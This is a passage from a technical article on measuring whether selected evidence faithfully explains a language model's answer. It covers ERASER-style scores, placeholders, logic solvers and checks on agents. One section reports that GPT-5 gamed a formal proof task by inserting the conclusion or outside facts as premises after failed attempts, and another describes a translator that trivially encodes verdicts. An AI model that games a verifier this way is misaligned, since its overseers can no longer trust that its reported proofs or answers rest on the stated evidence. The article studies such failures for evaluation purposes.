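Sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02, which looks excellent, but comprehensiveness is only 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07, which looks poor. The developer might conclude that the selected evidence is enough to produce the answer but that the model hardly needs it.

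The last row shows that the whole source text raises the probability by only 0.09, from 0.83 to 0.92, so deleting all of it could not have produced a comprehensiveness score above 0.09. The selection alone raises the probability by 0.07, which is 78 per cent of the increase from the whole text.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, built this correction into both scores. They turned sufficiency round, so that higher is better, and divided each score by the difference between full text and no text. With m(∅) for the probability when the model receives no text, their normalized scores come to

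$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{m(r) - m(\varnothing)}{m(x) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{NormComp} = \frac{m(x) - m(x \setminus r)}{m(x) - m(\varnothing)}$$

as long as the full text gives the highest of the four probabilities. They limit both scores to the range from 0 to 1. In the example, both are 0.07/0.09 ≈ 0.78. (Their empty input contained nothing at all. For a question-answering pipeline, it makes more sense to keep the question.)

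One case shows why normalization is necessary. A model had to say whether the Wikipedia comment "makes sense . have a good one ." was a personal attack. Annotators had marked no evidence because there was no attack. Before normalization, this empty selection scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency, because the model answered "no attack" even when it received nothing. After normalization, the evidence for harmless comments was barely more informative than an empty input.

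The normalized scores measure the selection's share of what the text adds to the answer's probability. In the example, the model gives the answer a probability of 0.83 without any text and 0.92 with the full text, so a user who read "78 per cent" as the selection's share of the answer would be badly misled. The scores are also unstable when the text adds little. If the selection-only probability were 0.89 instead of 0.90, normalized sufficiency would fall from 0.78 to 0.67.

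Limiting the score's range can also hide one-sided selection. Suppose a source text has slightly better evidence that Ilsa Torvane was born in Quendry than in Brask, and a model that reads all of it gives "the Tessarin" a probability of 0.55. If the selector passes on only the evidence for Quendry, the probability might rise to 0.97. ERASER's sufficiency score would then be −0.42, which would clearly indicate that the missing text mattered. Carton and colleagues count negative differences as zero, so their version would give this selection the best possible score.

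### Memory and repeated evidence

A comprehensiveness score can be low because the model memorized the answer in training or because the answer appears more than once in the document. The next table, again with invented figures, compares these two cases with one in which neither applies.

| Case | Full text | Selection only | Selection removed | Question only | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
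| New fact, stated once | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Remembered fact | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| New fact, stated twice | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

ERASER's two scores are identical in the last two rows, so only the question-only column distinguishes them. The probability without any text is high if memory is the cause and low if repetition is the cause, in which case adding either copy makes it high.

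If the model remembers the answer, almost any selection will look sufficient, including two sentences about beer. If the text repeats the evidence, the selected copy is enough for the answer, but the model may have relied on the other copy when it read the full text, so a good score does not identify the sentence it used. The developer can confirm repetition by deleting every passage that supports the answer and checking that the probability falls to about 0.10, and can remove the effect of memory by repeating the test with invented names. Elbakian and Carton's deletion test had no question-only condition, so it could not distinguish memory from repetition.

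Repetition also affects human selections. Carton and colleagues describe a comment with two insults, only one of which people had marked. The marked insult scored 1.0 for sufficiency and 0.001 for comprehensiveness.

A low comprehensiveness score can be accurate. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, points out that an unchanged answer after deletion can be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. If a model answers from memory even with the selected sentence in front of it, the sentence does not explain the answer and the low score is correct. The question-only result cannot show whether this happened.

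Carton and colleagues also examine the selection's internal structure by deleting randomly chosen parts of it, a little more each time, and plotting how both scores decline. If a selection consists of the two sentences needed to link Torvane to the Tessarin, nobody can derive the answer from it once either is deleted, so sufficiency falls quickly. The deleted sentence goes back into the rest of the text but doesn't supply the answer there without the other, so comprehensiveness falls slowly. If each sentence instead stated the full answer, the pattern would reverse, because the remaining sentence would still be sufficient and the deleted one would restore the answer to the rest of the text. Both scores decline slowly when a selection is padded with irrelevant sentences.

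On their six datasets, the evidence people selected for sentiment and personal attacks was mostly redundant, while evidence for questions and claims about a document depended more on having all its parts. In a pipeline that answers multi-step questions, some selections will therefore probably fail if even one sentence is missing.

The scores also depend on the model that reads the text. On five of the six datasets, Carton and colleagues found that human evidence was less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate of their four models, than for two much simpler ones. They warn against comparing scores across models, and a developer who replaces the answering model will need to measure the scores again.

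### When a model gives no probabilities

Many commercial models return only text, so the simplest substitute is to count how often the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines both scores this way and deletes the same number of randomly chosen words as a control. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) also works from labels, and treats the model's answers from the full text as correct. This is the right standard for an explanation, because the selection has to account for the answer the model gave, even if that answer was wrong.

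Counting changed answers is a coarse measure, however. In the worked example, "the Vistula" is the most probable answer in all four conditions, so a model that always gives its most probable answer would never change it, and both scores would be zero.

If the model samples its answers at random, a developer can run each prompt many times and estimate the original answer's probability from the share of runs that give it. Small differences in probability take many more runs to detect than large ones. The developer would need about 160 runs of each prompt for the gap between 0.92 and 0.85 to be twice its standard error, and about 1,600 for the gap between 0.92 and 0.90. If the answers are free text, the developer also has to decide which replies count as the same answer.

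Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, avoid most of these calls by training a small substitute model on a large model's prompts and responses. The substitute estimates how well sentences in a prompt fit sentences in the response. A second network learns to select prompt sentences that fit the response well and leave out those that fit it badly, an objective that resembles sufficiency and comprehensiveness. After training, this network can explain a response without calling the large model again.

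If the answer changes when a selected sentence is removed, that is stronger evidence that the model used the sentence than a good fit between the sentence and the answer. "Warsaw lies on the Vistula" fits the answer "the Vistula" even if the large model recalled the river from its training. Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures associations and does not model causes.

### The objection that texts with holes are unfamiliar

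Deleting part of a text can produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model's confidence then falls, the cause could be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, attribute the most concrete version of this objection to Hooker and colleagues, and they think it needs a better argument. They say there is no doubt that, for a particular trained model, replacing part of the input caused the fall, and that a model trained to handle such inputs would be a different model.

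Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's output on a kind of input absent from its training data depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. Hase and colleagues imagine a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, the experimenter replaces it with a blank marker. No training example contained only that marker, so the model's output for it is more or less arbitrary, and every importance score includes that output.

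Researchers have proposed several replies.

- Train the model on damaged texts as well as whole ones. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with 50 to 95 per cent of its words replaced. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the models coped much better with deletions.
- Train a new model on the reduced texts. When Carton and colleagues did this with human-marked evidence, accuracy on that evidence rose on four of six datasets, so part of the earlier loss came from unfamiliar input. But the new model may not use the evidence as the original did.
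- Blur words instead of deleting them. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses a method by Zhao and Aletras that randomly erases some of the numbers representing each word inside the model. A word with an importance of 0.8 keeps about 80 per cent of its numbers in the sufficiency test and 20 per cent in the comprehensiveness test. This requires access to the model's internals, and half-erased words may be unfamiliar too.

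This problem is smaller for pipelines that select whole sentences. Their answering step normally receives a few sentences, so the selection-only condition is ordinary input. Removing those sentences from the document is more likely to cause trouble, because a later sentence that begins "She moved there" may have lost the name and place it refers to. Deleting the same number of unselected sentences is a useful control. If that lowers the model's confidence as much as deleting the selection does, the drop may come from damage to the text.

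*From Plausible to Actionable* also warns that when tests use newly written text, language models may respond to hidden patterns in model-generated text, such as by favoring their own writing. A substituted sentence should therefore differ from the original as little as possible, as when "Danube" replaces "Vistula".

### Collapsed predictions in a 2024 evaluation

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found another way these tests can fail. They asked language models which words in a text had mattered for an answer, and compared the replies with words selected using gradients and attention weights. To measure faithfulness, they masked the chosen words and counted how often the answer changed. This part of the study used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all now old.

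The table gives results for e-SNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each cell shows the percentage of changed answers before and after Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the model for the task.

| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the model named | 1.0 → 16.3 | 1.3 → 33.0 | 15.3 → 22.3 |
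| Words with the largest gradients | 0.0 → 50.0 | 1.7 → 46.7 | 22.0 → 45.0 |
| Random words | 0.3 → 27.0 | 1.3 → 26.7 | 18.0 → 28.3 |
| Words marked by people | 0.7 → 50.0 | 1.0 → 50.0 | 24.0 → 51.0 |
| All words | 0.0 → 68.7 | 0.0 → 57.3 | 79.0 → 81.3 |

Before fine-tuning, Mistral and Llama 2 never changed an answer when the entire text was masked. Llama 2 labelled more than 80 per cent of the examples "entailment". When a model's predictions have collapsed like this, every selection looks unfaithful, and the scores cannot show which selection is better. The bottom row of the table reveals this problem, as the no-text condition does in the normalized scores. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that collapsed predictions may explain why earlier studies reached inconsistent conclusions about the faithfulness of language models' explanations.

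After fine-tuning, masking the words with the largest gradients changed far more answers than masking the words the models had named. For Mistral and Llama 3, masking the named words changed fewer answers than masking random ones. Part of this gap may exist because the models sometimes named too few words, or words that were not in the text, which left fewer words to mask. The results describe the fine-tuned models, which may work differently from the originals.

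A third dataset shows the opposite problem. The models were already good at its task, identifying a medical occupation from a short biography, and fine-tuning made them less sensitive to masking. For Mistral, masking the human-marked words changed 44.0 per cent of answers before fine-tuning and 14.2 per cent afterwards. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to use more clues from elsewhere in the biography. A falling score can therefore mean that a model has found more evidence in the text, as in the example of the fact stated twice.

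### Selections that a legal expert rejected

A selection can also do well on these scores and be nearly useless to a person. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained LEGAL-BERT, a small model for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract fragments of each case that would explain the predictions. A legal expert read the fragments from ten cases without the surrounding text and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one.

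| Measure | Random fragments | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Normalized comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Macro F1 from the fragments alone | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Cases in which the fragments failed both of the expert's criteria | – | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC had the highest normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the methods in the study, but the expert rejected most of its selections. Many were broken snippets, such as "stated that, based" or "000.8. on 28". Another expert had selected evidence from the same cases by hand, mostly as whole paragraphs or long passages. These selections were shorter in total than MaRC's, and the judging expert considered them far more sufficient.

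The automatic scores could be right despite the expert's verdict. LEGAL-BERT may respond to such snippets, which would make them faithful to the model but no help to a lawyer. Still, the scores are weaker evidence than they seem. MaRC searches for fragments that are sufficient and comprehensive, so good results on those measures are unsurprising. ISR looks for fragments whose removal changes the prediction most and, as expected, does better on comprehensiveness than on sufficiency. Removing random fragments had 45 per cent of the effect of removing everything, which suggests that evidence was spread through the cases or that the gaps themselves affected the model's predictions.

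The automatic tests also gave conflicting results. Fragments chosen by attention weights scored 0.26 for normalized sufficiency, close to random, but they gave a macro F1 of 0.73, not far below the 0.77 from the full text. The model usually reached the right label from them, but with less confidence. When Namazov and colleagues ran a further test, removing words and retraining the model, ISR did better than MaRC.

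The study has only ten cases and one judging expert, so MaRC's seven rejections against ISR's nine do not show that MaRC is better. The researchers also tried to replace the expert with language models. The best of the three, Llama-3.1 70B, reached an agreement of 0.40 with the expert on sufficiency, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.71. The simplest change for a pipeline is to select whole sentences, which would have avoided most of the broken snippets.

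### Whether the text contains an answer at all

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat sufficiency as a property of the text. A text is sufficient context for a question if some plausible answer exists given the information in the text. ERASER's sufficiency, by contrast, compares two outputs of a model, so it depends on the model's knowledge and reading comprehension.

A text can get a good ERASER score without being sufficient context. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" is not enough to answer the question about the river, but it would get an excellent score with a model that knows Warsaw. A text can also contain everything needed and score badly because the model misreads it. In one of Carton and colleagues' examples, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in another. People marked these two words as enough to show a contradiction, but the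 model did not predict one from them, and their sufficiency score was 0.002 out of 1.

Joren and colleagues do not require the answer in the text to be true, so the Danube version of the Curie sentences counts as sufficient. Their check also doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a developer can use it while a pipeline is running. They tested several automatic raters on 115 hard examples that people had labelled. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, matched the labels 93 per cent of the time when given one worked example. Checking whether the text contained the correct answer, which requires knowing that answer, matched them 81 per cent of the time.

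The large models of 2024 still answered correctly 35 to 62 per cent of the time when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of this. They also found yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, texts that gave part of the missing information while the model supplied the rest, and mistakes by the rater. They advise against refusing every question with insufficient context, because this would discard many correct answers. Combining the sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10 per cent. A developer who wants the selection to explain the answer has a reason to be stricter, because a correct answer from an insufficient selection must rest partly on something else.

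The same study suggests a weakness in the question-only baseline. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined all the questions when given no text, but only 18.6 per cent when given retrieved text. A model can therefore decline every question without a passage, yet answer some from memory when given one, even if the passage is unhelpful. Telling the model to guess, or supplying an unrelated passage, gives a better estimate of what it can answer from memory.

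A developer can also use Joren and colleagues' definition to check the selector, by rating both the source text and the selection for sufficiency. The definition counts a text as insufficient if it is contradictory and does not settle the conflict. A source text with equally good evidence for two birthplaces is therefore insufficient, but a selection containing only the evidence for Brask would be sufficient. If only the selection is sufficient, the selector may have removed one side of a disagreement. If only the source text is sufficient, the selector has probably left out a sentence that the answer needs.

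## Limiting what the answering step can do

A pipeline that passes these tests on a hundred questions can still answer the next one from memory, even with the training and decoding remedies in place. To make premise 4 hold by design, a developer has to remove whatever the answering step could use instead of the selection. The table lists four ways to do this.

| Measure | Route it closes | Route it leaves open | Main cost |
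|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the question or the answer options | The question prompts a remembered answer. | The selection hints at the question. | The model may draw a conclusion nobody asked for. |
| Replace names with placeholders | "Curie" or "Warsaw" prompts a remembered river. | A description identifies the person. | Answers that need background knowledge fail. |
| Use a model that doesn't know the answer | The answering model recalls the river. | The selector's memory shapes the selection. | A weaker model reads less well. |
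| Give the selection to a logic program | The answering step recalls the river or reasons badly. | The translating model adds a remembered fact. | Many texts are hard to translate into logic. |

### Withholding the question or the options

The 2022 selection-inference system withheld the question from the answering step. This removes a cue for recalling the answer, but the model can still use what it learned in training. Given "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and asked what follows, a model could still write that she was born on the Vistula, even though the evidence doesn't mention the river.

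This measure also suits few tasks. Most pairs of sentences support several conclusions, and worked examples can show which kind to draw only if all the questions have the same form. For the model to compare two dates or count prizes, its prompt has to indicate that a comparison or a count is needed. A later call must also match the conclusion to the question, and in that call the model can still answer from memory.

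Hiding the answer options prevents the model from picking the one that looks most likely, a strategy that beat chance for nearly every model Balepur and colleagues tested. The answering step then has to write its own answer, which code compares with the options. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and a model that does the matching has to see the options.

### Replacing names with placeholders

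Code can replace each name in the selection and the question with a numbered placeholder, then put the real name back into the answer.

| Original | With placeholders |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | PERSON1 was born in CITY1. |
| Warsaw lies on the Vistula. | CITY1 lies on RIVER1. |
| Which river runs through Marie Curie's birthplace? | Which river runs through PERSON1's birthplace? |

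The model should answer "RIVER1", which code changes back to "the Vistula". The Danube version and the invented version produce the same prompt, so the model cannot treat them differently. If it answers "RIVER1", the pipeline outputs "the Danube" for the first and "the Tessarin" for the second. If the selector leaves out the sentence about the river, the model has no river placeholder to use. If it then answers "Vistula" from memory, code can reject the answer because it isn't on the list.

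Placeholders do not ensure good reasoning. The selection contains only one river, so a model could answer "RIVER1" without using the first sentence. A model that does this would also pick the only river if the selector had wrongly chosen the sentences about Paris and the Seine.

Numbering the placeholders keeps different entities distinct. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes a system for detecting evasive answers from politicians, notes that a single placeholder for all people "collapses identity distinctions". Similarly, if Warsaw and Paris both became "CITY", nobody could tell which river ran through Curie's birthplace. The opposite problem arises when a text uses two names for one person. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) note that their software generally gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders,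 which breaks the link between sentences about him.

Masking fails when a description identifies someone without a name. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the 44th president of the world's most powerful country. A question about the birthplace of the woman who discovered radium also names nobody, so the software leaves it unchanged. A model can then get from radium to Curie, Warsaw and the Vistula without using the selection. Code can still reject "the Vistula", but it can't catch a remembered answer that is a number, a date or "yes". If the question is whether this woman won more than one Nobel Prize, a remembered "yes" looks the same as one based on the text.

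How much anonymization harms performance depends on what the question requires. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) asked a model which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The model answered "the United Kingdom" and referred to its last knowledge update. When a placeholder hid the word "Europe", it answered with a placeholder it had made up. In a pipeline, this failure is desirable because the model had no evidence. It is harmful when the selection is sound but the answer also requires common knowledge, such as which countries are in Europe.

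### Using a different answering model

A developer can also choose an answering model that is less likely to have memorized the answer. The tests with altered passages showed that smaller models often rely less on memory. But even smaller models store many facts, and some are poor at reading comprehension.

To limit what a model could recall from training, Cohen and colleagues replaced the names of people, places and other entities throughout the training text, then trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch. For comparison, they trained identical models on the original text. Their software missed 10 to 13 per cent of names, and they deliberately left numbers and dates in place. Even so, the models trained on the altered text had close to chance accuracy when given no supporting text.

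When given supporting text, the models trained on placeholders did better than the ordinary ones. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on each task. Scores are per cent accuracy, except for FEVER, which uses F1.

| Task | Ordinary training | Training on placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 49.8 | 56.7 |
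| Natural Questions | 25.9 | 30.6 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| HaluBench (detecting unsupported answers) | 70.4 | 80.3 |

Each placeholder is a single token, so it may be easier to copy than a real name. That could explain part of the gain on the first two tasks, but not the gain on FEVER, where the answer is a verdict. These models are also very small by current standards, and nobody has shown that a large model trained this way could handle long arguments as well as an ordinary one.

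Changing the answering model does not affect the selector, which can still choose one-sided evidence because of information from its training. A developer can run the question-only baseline to check that the new model answers fewer questions correctly without evidence.

### How a solver answers from formulas

A solver is an ordinary program that works out what follows from a set of formulas and stores no facts of its own. A language model must first translate the selection into formulas. For the Curie question, this could work as follows.

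1. The model chooses a vocabulary, such as BornIn for a person and a city, and LiesOn for a city and a river.
2. It translates each selected sentence into a fact:

$$\text{BornIn}(\text{curie}, \text{warsaw}), \qquad \text{LiesOn}(\text{warsaw}, \text{vistula})$$

3. It writes a rule for what the question means. The rule below applies to every person p, city c and river r, with ∧ for "and" and → for "implies":

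$$\text{BornIn}(p,c) \land \text{LiesOn}(c,r) \rightarrow \text{BirthRiver}(p,r)$$

4. It turns the question into a query, which asks for an r that makes BirthRiver(curie, r) true.
5. The solver finds that the rule applies when c is Warsaw and r is the Vistula.
6. Code or another model call turns the result back into a sentence.

If the second fact contained "danube", the solver would return the Danube. If the selection contained only the sentences about Paris and the Seine, and the model translated them accurately, the solver would find no answer.

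*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, Faithful CoT, that divides the labour in this way. The code its language model writes accurately shows how the system computed the answer, but Lyu and colleagues do not claim that anyone can see how the model arrived at the code. To answer whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes the densities of pears and water into the program from memory, so the solver's answer depends on remembered facts.

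Logic-LM (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) guarantees faithful reasoning only if it translates the problem into logical formulas correctly. GPT-4's formulas ran for 79.9 per cent of the problems in FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, but for only 32.6 per cent of those from a law school admission test. When the formulas failed to run, the system fell back on chain of thought, where the model could again answer from memory. On the law school test, the system answered 43.0 per cent of all problems correctly. The formulas that ran gave the right answer in 60.0 per cent of cases, or about 20 per cent of all the problems, so more than half of the correct answers came from the fallback.

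### What the translator can add

Using a solver moves the opaque part of the pipeline into the translation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) classifies the errors that can occur in that step. The table applies its categories to a Curie selection that wrongly contains only "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891" and "Paris lies on the Seine".

| Error | What the translator writes | What the solver can prove |
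|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | BornIn(curie, paris) | The Seine |
| Dropped condition | A rule that no longer mentions the birthplace | The Seine |
| Added facts | BornIn(curie, warsaw) and LiesOn(warsaw, vistula) | The Vistula |
| Conclusion as a premise | BirthRiver(curie, vistula) | The Vistula |
| Contradiction | A fact and its opposite | Anything |

Every proof in the last column is valid. The third and fourth rows are parametric bypass, one step earlier than before.

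Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, three times each. The models wrote formulas and proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. In one version, a single call wrote both. In another, one call wrote the formulas and a second had to prove the conclusion without changing them, although it also received the original text.

In the two-call version, GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues examined 105 of these cases and found that the model had added the conclusion as a premise in 59 and general knowledge missing from the text in another 17. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. Comparing the formulas from the two calls reveals such additions, and code could prevent them by restoring the original formulas before checking the proof.

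DeepSeek-R1 added a premise in only one run, but its translations contained errors that this comparison cannot detect. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The model translated the premise as if it were the statement to be proved, which made the proof trivial, as the model had noted in its written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, missed the error.

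Splitting the work also made the answers worse. GPT-5's accuracy on FOLIO fell from 85.3 per cent with one call to 69.9 per cent with two. When the single call gave a wrong verdict, the formulas were usually accurate. The judge found no translation fault in 95 of 124 such cases across both models. This is little evidence about correct verdicts, which can also rest on bad translations.

A translator can even decide the answer before the solver runs, much as a dominant selector can decide it before the answering step. *FaithformBench* (2026) describes a hypothetical translator that outputs "0 = 0" for every valid argument and "0 = 1" for every invalid one. The solver would return the right verdict each time, even though the formulas would not represent the argument.

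### A solver on real contracts

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline that decides whether a statement follows from a confidentiality agreement, contradicts it or does neither. A language model picks out the relevant clauses, translates them into formulas, and writes any assumptions as explicit formulas too. The solver Z3 then gives the verdict. The researchers also had the language model judge the same formulas itself.

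The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the share of all cases in which a system concluded that a statement followed from the contract when the contract did not settle it.

| Model | Model judges text | Model judges formulas | Solver judges formulas | Wrong "follows": text → solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 20.3 → 3.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 17.4 → 8.2 |
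| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 25.9 → 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 12.1 → 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 30.4 → 11.3 |

Always choosing the most common label would be right 48 per cent of the time, and the solver beat that with only two of the five translators. However, it at least halved the share of unsupported "follows" verdicts for every model. Part of that fall probably comes from programs that gave no verdict. For DeepSeek, correct and wrong verdicts together cover only about 77 per cent of cases.

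Language models were more accurate than the solver on the same formulas, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to assumptions that were not in the formulas. The solver is therefore the better choice for someone who wants the selection to explain the answer.

Some inferences that lawyers accept also fail under strict logic. One contract lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. It does not strictly follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. Wang and colleagues relabelled the data by this standard and moved 71 examples from "follows" to "neither".

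Developers can make it easier to find premises that the model added during translation. Pan and colleagues' prompts place each formula beside the sentence it translates, and code could reject any formula that has no matching sentence. If the model lists its assumptions separately, the developer can rerun the solver without them and check whether the answer changes. Replacing names with placeholders before translation would also make it harder for the model to add facts about a named place such as Warsaw. These steps don't prevent mistranslation, so someone still has to compare the formulas with the text.

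### Checking support after the answer

A developer can also leave the answering step alone and check its output. An entailment check uses a model to judge whether the answer follows from the selection. It would reject "the Vistula" for the Danube version, and it should also reject it when the selection gives only Curie's birthplace. In the second case, however, the checking model may supply the missing river from its training, so the check is safer with placeholders.

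If the selection does contain both sentences, "the Vistula" passes the check whether or not the answering step used them. A check of this kind can show that the selection supports the answer, but not that the selection produced it. Showing support is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is justified.

In *Generate but Verify*, Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025) studied systems that give an answer and predict whether the retrieved passages support it. They call a supported answer "faithful", much as Chen and Fleming do. They tested six models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. A system gets a higher F1 score when it gives supported answers, recognises them as supported, and does not accept unsupported ones.

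Checking whether the passages supported an answer worked best after the model had given it. With a prompt that asked for reasoning first, this check scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher than assuming that every answer was supported. Asking beforehand whether the passages contained an answer gained 0 to 3.8 points. The later check has an advantage because it can use the answer the model gave.

Another method generates one answer with the passages and one without, then compares the model's confidence in each. Filice and colleagues tested how well it detects whether the passages support the answer, and it gained at most 0.3 points over simply assuming that they do. It may be better at detecting whether the passages influenced the answer, but the researchers did not test this.

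### Agents that must meet requirements first

Some systems do not report a conclusion until the agent has collected specified evidence. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a company that accepts a software vulnerability report for investigation if the report has a description and either a severity rating with a reviewed advisory or a link to a published advisory. PRIME handles such a case in four steps.

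1. Before anyone examines the evidence, the system fixes which combinations of checks justify each conclusion. A failed check therefore cannot lead the agent to rewrite the requirements.
2. The agent chooses checks, and a separate program records the results.
3. The program refuses any conclusion that lacks a complete combination.
4. The program points the agent to checks that could justify a stronger conclusion. It can also run them itself if the agent stops early.

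The program ensures only that the recorded checks justify accepting the report, and the agent may have decided to accept it after a first glance. But if the agent stops without a permitted conclusion, the program uses fixed rules to compute and report the strongest conclusion that the checks justify, so in that case the recorded evidence determines the answer.

Khosravi and Huo tested the system with Qwen2.5-32B on 480 tasks based on public records, in which code could do every check exactly. They also tested it on another 240 tasks in which the language model had to judge some of the evidence from text. The table shows how often, in per cent, the reported conclusion was unsupported, and a score out of 100 that is higher for stronger supported conclusions.

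| Agent | Exact checks: unsupported | Score | Model judgments: unsupported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the requirements, no refusals | 26.7 | 38.0 | 4.2 | 58.5 |
| Program can refuse | 0.0 | 30.1 | 1.7 | 47.4 |
| Program can refuse and directs checks | 0.0 | 45.5 | 4.6 | 57.5 |
| Same, and program runs remaining checks | 0.0 | 59.2 | – | – |
| Same as third row, with a second judgment | – | – | 0.8 | 55.1 |

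Showing the agent its requirements was not enough to make it follow them. The zeros, however, follow from the set-up, because the agent was scored against the same rules that controlled it. When a model judged the evidence, the full system drew slightly more unsupported conclusions than the agent without refusals, because its directions led to more judgments and so to more mistakes. A second judgment reduced unsupported conclusions to 0.8 per cent. A model's memory could also affect its judgments. When checking whether a text places Warsaw on the Vistula, for example, it may record "yes" because it remembers the fact.

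The method also needs requirements written in advance, which is practical for reviewing records but not for open questions. When a language model wrote them from a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results, it left out the deadline extensions that some trials can obtain. Its requirements led to 70 unsupported conclusions across 1,999 trials, 55 of them involving trials that had filed for such an extension.
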